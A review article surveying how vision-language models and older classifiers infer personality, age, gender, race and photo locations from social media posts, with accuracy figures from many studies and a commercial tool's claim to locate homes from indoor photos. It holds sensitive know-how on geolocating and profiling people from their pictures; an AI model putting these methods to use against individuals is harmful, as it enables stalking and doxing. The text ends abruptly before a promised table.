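# Inferring personality, movements and unusual behaviour from the photos and locations people share on social media

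## What a post contains and how software draws conclusions from it

Attribute inference is the estimation of something a person did not disclose from things they did disclose. On social media, the estimates are based on photos, videos and check-ins, which are posts recording that a user is at a named place at a given time. The estimates cover facts such as age and home city, as well as personality, the next place a person will visit, and whether someone's behaviour has departed from its routine. Such work predates today's AI models by more than a decade. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) traces it to Lindamood and colleagues, who estimated hidden details of social-network users with a modified Bayes model (a method that combines the probabilities attached to separate clues), and to Weinsberg and colleagues, who inferred users' gender from their film ratings alone. The newer tool is the vision-language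 model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text.

### What one post carries

A photo of three friends at a café table, posted on a Saturday afternoon, shows their faces and clothes, a menu board, and a strip of street through the window. The image file may hold EXIF data, in which the camera records the time, the device model and, if the phone's location setting is on, coordinates. Many platforms strip this data from the copy that other users can download, though the platform may have read it first. The user can also add a location tag by hand, whether or not the file has coordinates. The post includes a caption and tags naming the other two friends, who may have had no say in being tagged. The platform adds a posting time and an audience setting, which determines who can collect the post.

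A video adds voices, movement and a changing background. A check-in links a user and a time to a point of interest (POI), a named place such as a café, gym or clinic that is stored in a database, usually with a category and coordinates. A check-in has fewer parts than a video, but a program can count them without interpreting a picture.

Some of these details give away far more than others. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a picture can reveal into four levels. A recognisable face or a passport number is at the top, because either identifies a person on its own. The second level includes a full name, which needs a little outside information to single someone out, and sensitive facts such as a medical condition. The third includes age, occupation, location cues and signs of lifestyle, which identify a person only in combination. Belongings and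 home interiors are at the bottom.

The same team asked 17 people to answer 22 yes-or-no questions about a sample of 65 images, with two or three people judging each image. Agreement was above 90% on objective matters such as visible medical or financial information, but between 55% and 68% on race, emotional state and lifestyle. This makes it hard to score software on those attributes, because there is no firm answer to score against when people disagree about what a picture shows.

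### Disclosure and inference

A user who writes "turning 27 today" discloses an age, while software that estimates 27 from a first name, a hairstyle and some slang infers it. A disclosed age can be wrong too, since people lie about their age, but only the inference has a measurable error rate. Coordinates stored in a photo file fall between disclosure and inference, because they are not estimated but the user may not know they are there.

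Inference usually takes several steps, and each can fail. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dormitory room with a football team's logo on the wall. GPT-4V recognised the Green Bay Packers logo and concluded that the occupant probably lived in Wisconsin. The guess was right, but Packers fans live in other states too. The precision of such inferences depends on how much the scene contains. When Nield (2026), in *What to remove from photos before posting online*, gave three chatbots a photo of the Strand in London, all three placed it correctly from the vehicles and buildings. For a nearly empty road in Russia, they identified only the country.

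What people disclose about themselves online contributes to what models can infer about them (*Beyond PII*, 2025).

### The common steps

The procedure varies little from study to study. Researchers collect posts from a set of users, then either compute features or give the whole posts to a vision-language model (VLM). Features are numbers that summarise the posts, such as the average colour of the pictures or the share of check-ins at gyms. Researchers who use features must also train a statistical model on some of the people whose answers they already know, so that it learns which features go with which answers. With either method, they compare the estimates with the truth for people whose answers they know, to estimate the error rate for everyone else. If they trained a model on features, they test it on people whose data they held back from training.

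Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used VLMs in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* because researchers who study opinion on X cannot tell whose opinions the posts represent. They gathered 263 profiles of US users who had posted about their own birthdays, which established their ages, and trained annotators labelled gender and race. They then removed the birthday posts, gave OpenAI's models progressively more of each profile, and asked each time for an age band (out of six), a gender and a race. The table gives the percentage of users for whom the answer was right.

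| Input | Age band | Gender | Race | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35 | 94 | 69 | 23 |
| + short biography | 44 | 94 | 72 | 30 |
| + one post | 51 | 95 | 77 | 40 |
| + two more posts | 52 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| + profile picture | 58 | 98 | 85 | 49 |

The average error in age fell from about 10 years to 5.5 over the same five conditions. Although each attribute was right most of the time, the profiles of half of the users had at least one attribute wrong (last column).

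These figures probably overstate how well the software performs. Yang and colleagues excluded users whose gender or race was unclear, which removed the hard cases. The annotators relied on first names as evidence of gender and selfies as evidence of race, and the models received some of the same clues. The gain in the bottom row is also hard to attribute because that condition used a different model. GPT-5's programming interface did not accept images at the time, so the researchers switched to the older GPT-4o.

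How much a picture adds seems to depend on what the text already reveals. On the synthetic data in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), adding images raised the average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9, and for age from 7.2 to 44.0. In Yang and colleagues' data, names were nearly enough to infer gender without pictures.

### One model in place of many

Before vision-language models (VLMs), a team that wanted to estimate age from photos collected thousands of photos labelled with ages and trained a model on them. The model could estimate only age, so each additional trait required a new set of labelled photos and another round of training. The training photos nearly always showed the person whose trait was being estimated.

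A VLM converts an image and a written question into tokens, the same kind of numerical unit, and processes them together in one network. Its developers trained it on a very wide range of text and pictures, from which it learned to associate, for example, logos with cities and plug sockets with countries, without being trained specifically for this purpose. To estimate a different trait, the user changes the question. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a general model with no special training put 66% of users in the correct one of three age bands, compared with 51% for M3, a system built for the task. From usernames alone, GPT-5 identified gender correctly for 91% of users, compared with 84% and 78% for two specialised programs.

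Tömekçe and colleagues tested whether a model could infer personal facts from images that mostly don't show people. They took images from Reddit, most of them without any part of a person visible, and recorded 554 facts about the posters, such as sex, income, education and place of residence. GPT-4V got 77.6% right overall, from 94.5% for sex to 46.3% for income. The researchers recorded only facts they could work out from the images themselves, so the score is the share of what a patient human investigator could infer, not the share of all a stranger's private facts.

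Labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, which they priced at $1,400, while the model labelled the same set in five minutes for $12. Among the seven models they tried, the more generally capable ones were also more accurate. GPT-4V is now several generations old, so current models would very likely do better.

Personality is the main area where large language models have not replaced older systems. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and four smaller language models on inferring Big Five traits from written text, without training them for the task. None beat the strongest systems from before large language models.

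### The Big Five, reported and apparent

Most personality psychologists summarise how people differ using five traits, known as the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and reliability, and extraversion covers sociability and energy. Agreeableness covers consideration for others and trust in them. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, sadness and other negative emotions. Each trait is a scale on which most people are near the middle, so "an extravert" is shorthand for someone towards the high end of extraversion.

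Psychologists usually measure the traits with questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements, such as "Is outgoing, sociable", and takes five to ten minutes (Soto and John, 2017, *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*). The respondent rates each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and each trait score combines the ratings for the eight to ten statements about that trait. Some statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "Is relaxed, handles stress well" lowers the neuroticism score. The reversed statements partly offset some people's habit of agreeing with everything. Soto and John's 60-item successor has equal numbers of regular and reversed statements.

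A score obtained this way measures self-reported personality. Apparent personality is the score that strangers assign after seeing a person's pictures or videos. *First Impressions* (2018) stresses that this score depends on the observer as well as the person observed. The two scores can differ a good deal for the same person, and much of the confusion about what software can infer from a face comes from reports that do not specify which score the software predicted.

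Apparent personality is much easier to predict than self-reported personality. Liao, Song and Gunes (2022), in *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, tested the same set of models on both. They scored the models with the concordance correlation coefficient, which, unlike ordinary correlation, also penalises predictions for being too high, too low or too bunched together. The best model averaged about 0.63 on apparent traits and 0.18 on self-reported ones. The comparison is imperfect because the apparent scores were for 15-second YouTube clips, while the self-reports came from people recorded in long conversations. But the earlier *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (2017) used both kinds of score for the same users and found a gap in the same direction, with 54% accuracy for self-assessed traits and 65% for traits rated by 12 assessors.

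Liao and colleagues' explanation is that a model given only outward behaviour is in the same position as the strangers who did the rating. It can also learn the raters' preconceptions about gender and ethnicity, and it is scored as accurate when it reproduces them. Even a correct rating may be based on little evidence. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, had 27 models rate apparent personality in short videos and then questioned them about the behaviour in each clip. For 51% of the correct ratings, the models failed to identify the relevant cues.

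### Measuring accuracy

Precision and recall are suitable measures for yes-or-no questions. Precision is the share of the software's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photos show a clinic, and a program flags 90 photos, 45 of them correctly. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 50%. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, also found higher recall than precision when they asked three VLMs about 67 private attributes in each of 8,000 images. The models rarely missed an attribute but often reported one the human annotator had not marked.

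Some of those apparent false alarms were correct detections that the annotators had missed. In a sample of images where all three models reported a visible age group and the annotator had not, the models were right 64% of the time. For gender, they were right only 18% of the time, and statues, drawings and dolls caused some of the errors.

The natural measure for location guesses is error distance, the number of kilometres between the guess and the true location. Researchers often report the median error or the share of guesses within a fixed radius. Others score by place name, and these scores depend heavily on how specific the answer must be. GPT-4V correctly identified where the Reddit images originated in 79.3% of cases when naming the country was enough, and in 34.8% when the answer had to match all the detail in the label, including the city or state if the label gave one.

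Software that predicts someone's next destination usually produces a ranked list of places. The hit rate at k is the share of cases in which the true destination is among the first k places on the list. This rate never falls as k grows, so a hit rate at 10 is not comparable with a hit rate at 1.

For trait scores, the suitable measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predicted and actual scores rise and fall together. To calculate it, researchers express each score as a distance from the average of its set, in standard deviations, then multiply each person's two values and average the products. A value of 0 means no linear relationship.

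Few people have a feel for what r = 0.3 amounts to, so it helps to turn it into a bet. Draw two people at random, Ana and Ben, and let the software predict that Ana is the more extraverted. If predictions and questionnaire scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (each is bell-shaped, and so is every weighted sum of the two), the questionnaire agrees with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula comes from geometry. The software ranks the pair correctly when the difference between the two predictions has the same sign as the difference between the two true scores. Those differences also correlate at r, so they can be drawn as two arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is r. They have opposite signs in a fraction arccos(r)/π of cases, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share of pairs ranked correctly. At r = 0 the arrows are at right angles and the software is right half the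 time.

At r = 0.17 the software ranks about 55% of pairs correctly, at 0.3 about 60%, and at 0.4 about 63%. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) illustrates r = 0.4 with height, where a father of above-average height has a son of above-average height 63% of the time. The best result for the Big Five in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) was r = 0.25, for conscientiousness, which is equivalent to ranking 58% of pairs correctly. Even at r = 0.8, the software would rank one pair in five wrongly, according to the table in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015).

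The questionnaires also limit how closely predictions can match their scores. The trial protocol *Effect of MDMA-assisted therapy on mood and anxiety symptoms in advanced-stage cancer* cites a correlation of about 0.76 between the scores of people who take the BFI-2 twice. If measurement noise explains all of the difference between the two sets of scores, even a perfect measure of the underlying trait would correlate with either set at only about 0.87, the square root of 0.76. The ranking formula applies only to r, so it cannot be used with the concordance figures of Liao and colleagues.

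## Working out where a photo or video was taken

Image geolocation uses what a picture shows to estimate where it was taken. It is often unnecessary, because the file may contain coordinates or the caption may name the place. When neither helps, software has to work from the picture alone, and its accuracy depends heavily on what is in the frame.

### Metadata and captions

If a photo file still has its EXIF coordinates, a program can simply read them. They are accurate enough that *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used coordinates from iPhones as the correct answers in a test of AI models. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee, whose location was revealed by a photo's metadata in 2012. The method fails if the coordinates are missing and gives a wrong answer if someone has edited them.

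Deleting a photo's metadata doesn't change the image, which may still show where it was taken. When Zhang and colleagues altered the metadata of their test photos, OpenAI's o3 model still named the right city for 27% of them, the same share as before.

A caption or hashtag may name the exact place or only the district. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), which tested models on Korean street views, found that the text accompanying a picture affected precision more than the model's size or design did. Hashtags can also mislead, because people use them for places they are only thinking about.

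Even a vague caption can determine a model's estimate of where a photo was taken. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave five models street photos from 30 cities, each with a true statement that the user had been near a reference point 0.5 to 6 km from the photo's location. When the photo contained few useful clues, the median ratio of the model's error to the reference point's distance was 1.00, so the models were typically giving the reference point as their answer. With more informative photos, the ratio fell to between 0.24 and 0.69. One of the five models was less accurate with the hint than without it.

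Zhang and Wang also asked the models to judge whether a photo was taken within 150 m of a named place. They scored the answers with d′, which measures, in standard deviations, how well a model separates true claims from false ones. None of the models reached a d′ of 1, which corresponds to 69% accuracy for a model with no bias towards yes or no. When the models accepted a false claim, they stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of cases.

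Shadows may be a better check when a photo contains them. Zhang and Wang describe work by Li and colleagues (2018) in which software worked out the sun's position from a single shadow and compared it with the position implied by the claimed time and place. It caught 91.5% of the falsified photos.

### Database matching and map cells

Before vision-language models (VLMs), researchers mainly used two methods to locate a picture from its content. The older one, matching, finds the most similar picture in a large database of photos with known coordinates and copies its location. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to work by Hays and Efros in 2008. Matching works well for landmarks, but it fails if the database has no picture of the place, and it mixes up places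 that look alike. According to *SpotAgent* (2026), a matching system from 2017 placed 7.2% of the photos in Im2GPS3k, a standard test set of Flickr photos, within 1 km of where they were taken.

The other method divides the Earth into cells and trains a classifier to pick the right one. It needs no matching photo, but it needs training photos from every cell, so greater precision requires more of them. If the классifier's answer is the centre of a square cell 10 km across, and photos come evenly from all over the cell, only about 3% of them will be within 1 km of that answer. Dividing the Earth's land into cells of this size would produce about 1.5 million cells, and MP-16, a common training set, has 4.7 million photos, or about three per cell.

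Designers ease the problem by using smaller cells where photos are plentiful. PIGEON, a classifier from 2024, placed 11.3% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km of where they were taken and 72.4% within 750 km.

Some of the standard tests have made both methods look more accurate than they are. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited five test sets in *Where or Who?* and found that in four of them, most of the photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the training data or database. In OpenStreetView-5M, a street-level set, the share was 98%. One person's photos tend to share a camera, a style and a region, so a program can get the location right by recognising whose photo it is.

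To measure the effect, they rebuilt three systems without the test photographers' pictures. The share of photos for which the systems named the right country fell by 27 to 39 percentage points. For PLONK, one of the three, it fell from 73% to 47%. Removing the same number of random photos changed the results by at most 1.2 points, so the loss came from the missing photographers and not from the smaller training set. This shortcut is also a privacy problem, because a person's old photos with coordinates could help a program locate their new ones.

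### Models that read the scene

A vision-language model can locate a photo without a photo database because it has learned links between objects and places in its general training. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro located a street scene in Jakarta. The words "KHUSUS INAP" and "KELUAR" pointed to Indonesia or Malaysia. The name Gambir, the initials of the railway company and the National Monument in the distance then narrowed the answer to Gambir station. Tropical plants and the road surface were supporting evidence.

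Zhang and Cheng sorted the cues that the model mentioned into 16 types. The model mentioned building style in 97% of the scenes, but its answers were most accurate when it cited a station, airport or bus stop, and next most accurate when it cited written text. Its errors were large when it cited vehicles, probably in part because Google blurs licence plates in Street View. Licence plates were legible in the photos that Luo and colleagues used, and were among the ten types of cue that models cited most often.

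These lists come from the models' written explanations, which may not match what determined their answers. Covering part of a picture is a more direct test of which details matter. Luo and colleagues showed o3 a photo of a church in Suzhou, China, with a distinctive steel cross, and it identified the church. After they covered the cross, it could name only the city. In pictures with several strong cues, though, covering one was sometimes not enough to hide the location.

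Relying on a few strong cues also makes the errors very uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of Zhang and Cheng's scenes within 1 km, yet its average error was 141 km. If a model recognises a station, its answer is almost exactly right. If it has only "Spanish colonial architecture" to go on, it may have to choose between Mexico City, Lima and Madrid, and a wrong choice will be thousands of kilometres off. The average error is therefore a poor guide to how close a typical answer will be.

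A video gives the software more chances to find a strong cue, because the camera moves and people talk. Part of EarthWhere, a test set that draws on videos, includes remarks by the person filming, such as a mention that they were on their way to school. Extra frames help less if they show the same buildings, because the software is likely to make the same mistake in each.

### What the tests found

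Luo and colleagues took 500 iPhone photos in and around six Californian cities, including on residential streets, and posed in more than 100 of the scenes so that the pictures would resemble personal posts more closely than tourist photos do. For comparison, they recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. These people could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of locating photos. The researchers counted the answers within 1,850 feet (564 m) of the true location, the distance at which California's privacy law treats a location as exact enough to be sensitive.

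| | Answered (%) | Median error (km) | Within 564 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99 | 37.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 4.4 | 17.4 |
| o3 | 81 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89 | 30.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The median errors cover only the photos for which the model gave an address, and the researchers removed outliers from the models' figures. GPT-4o has a median error of 400 m as a result, but it answered for only 13% of the photos, presumably the easy ones. The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts a missing answer as a miss. By that measure, the best model did about three times as well as the non-experts. However, non-experts are a low baseline, and these figures don't show how the models compare with experienced investigators.

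Luo and colleagues did not report the share of photos located to within 1 km, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the table implies that it is at least 20% and below 42%. The model located 20% of the photos to within 564 m. It answered for 85% of the photos, and fewer than half of those answers were within 1 km.

*Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International, warns that widely available AI tools can locate people's photos even without GPS metadata. As part of the same UK-funded project, Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the best at locating photos to within 1 km. It did so for 61% of the photos in GPTGeoChat, a set designed to resemble social media posts.

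About 85% of the GPTGeoChat photos contain text, so the 61% mostly reflects results on photos with signs or other writing. The same model scored 19.1% on Im2GPS3k. On street-level photos from around the world, many of them rural, only 11.6% of its guesses were within 100 km of the true location.

Some of the low scores in these tests reflect refusals. On average across the four sets, o3 gave no usable coordinates for a third of the images and o4-mini gave none for 61%, in many cases because the model declined to answer. Refusals protect the person in the photo only while the developer keeps that policy in place, and they don't protect against someone who switches to another model.

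The shares within 1 km in the following table are not a ranking of models, since the pictures differ so much.

| Source | Pictures | Model | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grainge and colleagues | Social-media-like, mostly with text | GPT-4.1 | 61 |
| Zhang and Cheng | Street panoramas in large cities | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 |
| Grainge and colleagues | Im2GPS (237 Flickr photos) | GPT-4.1 | 23 |
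| Grainge and colleagues | Im2GPS3k (about 3,000 Flickr photos) | GPT-4.1 | 19 |

Both models in the table are now more than a year old, and newer ones have not improved steadily. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) published a trial of 24 models in which Google's AI Mode came first and GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 placed 32.6% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 10 km, while Gemini 3.0 Flash placed 18.5%. Gemini placed only 29% within 2,000 km, so it probably gave no usable answer for many of the photos.

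In the most recent comparison, Jiang and colleagues removed the advantage of knowing the photographer. The general models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol then took the top two places on both test sets, ahead of systems built for geolocation. The standard rankings had put specialised systems first, so anyone who relied on those rankings would have underestimated the risk from chatbots that the public can already use.

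### Search and map tools

An agent is a program in which a model chooses and uses tools over several steps. For geolocation, the tools include web search, maps and reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online. An agent can find facts the model did not learn in training, if something online connects the scene to a place.

Zhang and colleagues built one such agent, GEO-Detective, which first estimates how hard a picture is to locate and then chooses its tools accordingly. They compared it with o3 alone on 1,000 Flickr photos. Among the photos they classed as difficult, the agent identified the right country for 40.1%, compared with 35.5% for o3 alone, and the right city for 11.7%, compared with 9.7%. It did slightly worse than o3 alone on the moderately difficult photos. Over the whole set, the gain comes to about two percentage points for both country and city.

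The agent also answered "unknown" much less often on the difficult photos, with the share falling from 45.8% to 22.6%. The share of correct countries rose by less than five points, so, by subtraction, the share of wrong countries roughly doubled, from 19% to 37%. A few more correct answers may be worth the extra errors to someone trying to find a person, but perhaps not to people who live at a wrongly identified address.

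Look-alike pictures cause some of these errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3 reverse image search without the agent's other tools, its country accuracy on moderately difficult photos fell from 60.1% to 50.9%. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) gave models access to Street View and Google Lens, but Zhang and Cheng say these tools sometimes added noise instead of improving the answer.

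Luo and colleagues found a larger benefit from tools. On 50 extra Street View images from various US states, o3 placed 34% within 564 m with tools and 16% without, a difference of only nine images. They also reran some of the Californian photos on which o3 had failed, this time with tools, and the median error fell from 64 km to 27 km. But these photos were chosen because the first attempt went badly, so a second attempt would probably look better even without tools.

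### Why private photos are harder

Landmarks are easy to locate because the internet is full of captioned pictures of them, many of which end up in databases and training sets. Test designers can include too many landmarks by accident. Zhang and Wang tried to avoid the most famous sights, but an early version of their automatic selection still returned places like the Brandenburg Gate and the Anne Frank House because it went through the candidates in order of fame. They fixed this by shuffling the list.

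Street View images are also easier to locate than private photos because the camera is outdoors on a public road, with the buildings in full view. Zhang and Cheng stitched together views in four directions for each location, whereas a snapshot shows one direction, and a face may fill half of it. All their locations were in or near the world's 1,000 most populous cities. An agent that can search Street View has a further advantage on such tests because the test images come from the same collection.

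Street-level tests can be hard. GPT-4.1's guesses were within 100 km of the correct location only 11.6% of the time on a test of roads worldwide. A high score on city streets is weak evidence that a model can locate photos or videos taken on country roads or in living rooms.

Selection also makes the test pictures easier. A human reviewer for Zhang and Wang discarded photos with nothing to identify the location, such as a sharp, well-lit picture of a blank wall. This is sensible for a test of how models use hints, but people post many such pictures. Zhang and colleagues did not choose their 1,000 Flickr photos by content, and 45% of them counted as difficult or worse. Neither o3 nor the agent named the right city for more than about 12% of those.

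Luo and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the settings became more private. The share of answers within 564 m was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes without people than for pictures of a person in a public place. It was almost 3 points lower again for pictures that showed both a home and a person. The share was 3.5% for 46 images in which the main clue was a reflection in glass or a car body. The researchers based this group on the case of Ena Matsuoka, a Japanese singer whose stalker found her home from a reflection in her eyes.

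The models usually got the metropolitan area right in these tests but failed to find the street. The area alone is still useful to someone who knows the person's name or has other photos to compare. All the pictures came from one US state, however, and the models might do worse in places that appear less often in their training data.

Together, these tests suggest that a good model can locate perhaps one in five ordinary outdoor photos to within about a kilometre, and far more if a street name or shop sign is legible. They provide no figure for private interiors, which Luo and colleagues excluded on legal and ethical grounds.

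### Raven and the inside of a house

The boldest commercial claim comes from the maker of Raven, an AI tool for locating photos that was formerly called GeoSpy. The company says Raven can now identify a specific house from a single photo taken inside, and it makes this capability available to police. Cox (2026) reported this in *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo*, for the news site 404 Media, on 16 October. A week later, Cawley (2026), in *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues*, gave the height of a person's towels as an example of a detail that could identify a home.

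The claim goes well beyond what the tests above measured. The best result for pictures of homes comes from photos taken outside, where a model can use the street, the front garden and the neighbouring houses. In indoor photos, plug sockets and window styles may indicate a country, but thousands of homes share them. To identify one address, software would need something that already links that room to the address, such as photos from an old property listing. If Raven works by this kind of matching, it should do well on homes with interior pictures online and badly on the rest, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

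False matches would matter as much as successes. Suppose a database covers 500,000 homes, and the software wrongly matches each photo to one home in 100,000. It would return five wrong homes on average, plus the right one if it is in the database. Identical kitchens in estates and apartment blocks would lead to more false matches. An independent test would therefore have to include photos of homes that are missing from the database, and record how often the software returns a match for them.

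## Reading personality from posted pictures and videos

A photo that gives no clue to its location may still reveal something about the person who posted it. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) lists marketing, recommendation systems and mental health detection among the uses of software that estimates personality from such data. Estimates from a single profile picture correlate only weakly with questionnaire results, at roughly 0.12 to 0.15 on average. Some published figures are far higher, usually because the software also used other data or because the trait scores came from strangers' ratings.

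### From picture to trait score

Older systems first turn each picture into numbers. *Analyzing Personality through Social Media Profile Picture Choice* (Liu, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2016) used 85 features. More than half describe colour, such as brightness, saturation and whether the picture is in black and white. Ten describe composition, including the number of distinct hues and whether the main subject is placed according to the rule of thirds. Five describe "image type", which covers whether the user kept the platform's default picture, whether the picture shows a face, and how many faces it shows. Commercial face-analysis programs supplied the rest, which cover apparent age, gender and race, the size and angle of the face, glasses, and expressions such as smiling or anger.

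Later studies added objects and scenes. Samani, Guntuku and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-platform and cross-interaction study of user personality*, ran each picture through an image-recognition network that gives a probability for each of 1,000 objects and 365 kinds of scene. They also took 4,096 numbers from the network's second-to-last layer, which summarise the picture's content but have no simple names. For users with many pictures, they averaged each feature across all of them.

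Both teams then fitted a linear regression, which predicts a trait score as a weighted sum of the features:

predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Many of the features overlap. Smiling, joy and positive mood, for example, are nearly the same measurement, and an ordinary regression with that many overlapping inputs tends to fit the quirks of its sample. The teams therefore used a variant called the elastic net, which chooses the weights that minimise

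(sum of squared errors) + λ₁ Σ|wⱼ| + λ₂ Σwⱼ².

The first penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the second spreads weight across features that rise and fall together. To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the users into ten groups, fitted the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until every user had a prediction from a model fitted without them.

A vision-language model (VLM) needs none of this. It receives a picture, or a sample of frames from a video, with an instruction to rate each trait from very low to very high. This is convenient, but nobody has fitted its ratings to questionnaire scores. The ratings depend on the VLM's general training, so people it rates as agreeable may not describe themselves that way.

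### Profile pictures on Twitter

Liu and colleagues' main sample had 66,502 Twitter users, far more than most studies of this kind. The researchers estimated each user's trait scores from up to 3,200 tweets rather than from questionnaires, using a text model that others had trained on about 70,000 Facebook users who had taken personality tests. The picture model was therefore trained to predict the text model's estimates. After adjustment for age and gender, its correlations with those estimates ran from about 0.15 for neuroticism to 0.19 for conscientiousness. With a correlation of 0.19, the picture model would put two random users in the same order as the text model 56% of the time.

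The text model's scores, which were the target of the predictions, were a poor substitute for what people said about themselves. Among the 254 users with enough tweets and a completed questionnaire, the text model's scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at between 0.15 (agreeableness) and 0.22 (conscientiousness).

These figures allow a rough check on what the picture model had learned. If pictures and tweets had nothing in common except the trait measured by the questionnaire, the correlation between picture scores and tweet scores would equal the product of their separate correlations with the questionnaire. For conscientiousness this gives 0.189 = r × 0.218, so the picture scores would have to correlate with the questionnaire at r = 0.87. That is higher than the correlation of about 0.76 between people's scores when they take a questionnaire twice, so pictures and tweets must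 share something else. It could be an online persona that differs from how people describe themselves, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or social background, which adjusting for age and gender does not remove.

The researchers also tested the method on 429 users who had filled in a questionnaire. The correlations for these users were 0.19 for openness, 0.15 for neuroticism, 0.13 for conscientiousness and just under 0.10 for extraversion. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

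The paper bases its descriptions of each type of user on the large sample. Users whose tweets suggested conscientiousness smiled more (r = 0.19) and tended to post a picture of one face, while those whose tweets suggested openness more often showed no face and favoured sharper, higher-contrast images. The questionnaire sample confirmed none of these patterns. Of its 260 tests of single features against single traits, three were significant at the 1% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. The sample may have been too small, but until someone repeats the work with questionnaires on a large scale, the finding about smiling applies only to people whose tweets suggest conscientiousness.

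### Collections of pictures on Flickr and Instagram

Samani and colleagues compared how well people's posted pictures, liked pictures and profile pictures predicted their personality. They studied 300 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr who had completed a Big Five questionnaire, using about 73,000 pictures the users had posted and 60,000 they had liked. Posted pictures gave the best predictions overall, especially for agreeableness, openness and neuroticism. A single profile picture did surprisingly well and was the best source for conscientiousness. The paper charts the correlations for each trait but does not list the values.

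All 300 held Flickr's "pro" accounts, whose owners are more likely than others to be keen photographers. They probably choose what to post more carefully than someone uploading holiday snaps. Five of the 17 earlier picture studies that Samani and colleagues list used the liked images of 300 Flickr users, apparently the same 300.

For a second sample of 334 people with accounts on both Flickr and Twitter, they estimated the traits from tweets, as Liu and colleagues had. Models trained on these tweet-based scores were about as accurate at predicting the first sample's questionnaire scores as models trained on questionnaires. This gives some support for text-based labels, but the models were only tested on whether they could place a person in the high or low group on a trait, where guessing is right half the time.

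The Instagram studies are smaller and disagree with each other. In *Personality Assessment Through the Situational and Behavioral Features of Instagram Photos*, Cooper, Blake and colleagues recruited 208 US undergraduates, who filled in the Hogan inventories. These cover traits similar to the Big Five and "dark side" tendencies such as arrogance and distrust. Commercial software tagged the contents of more than 33,000 of the students' photos, and the researchers reduced the tags to 13 themes, such as selfies, pets and athletics. Predictions from models built on these themes correlated with the trait scores at an average of 0.22 for the students used to fit the models. For students held back from the fitting, the average was 0.06, and for some traits the correlation was negative.

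That drop shows why it matters whether such a study tested on new people. Cooper and colleagues still conclude that trained viewers or software could deduce a user's most prevalent traits from recent photos, but their held-out result does not support this, at least for software that works from photo content.

At the other extreme, Skowron, Tkalčič and colleagues (2016), in *Fusing Social Media Cues*, reported correlations of up to 0.76. They had 62 participants, each with at least 30 Instagram pictures and 30 tweets, and compared the predictions with scores from a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The strongest results come from a model that combined the pictures with tweets, captions, follower counts and measures of influence. Compared with giving everyone the average score, using image features alone produced a larger typical error for openness and agreeableness, and a 6% to 8% smaller one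 for the other three traits.

Even the combined figures look too good. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.76. Well-calibrated predictions with that correlation would cut the typical error by 1 − √(1 − 0.76²), or 35%, but the actual error fell by only 11%, from 0.75 points to 0.67. Either the predictions were bunched much too close to the average, or the small sample greatly inflated the correlation.

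### What pictures add to other data

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a benchmark for social media data in general. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. "Digital footprints" are everything a user leaves behind, including posts, likes, activity counts and profile details, and most of the studies did not use pictures. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) covered only Facebook and found nearly the same range.

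The table lists those results alongside the picture studies. The third row shows a 2014 study by Celli, Bruni and Lepri of roughly 100 Facebook users, the only study in Marengo and Montag's collection that used pictures alone.

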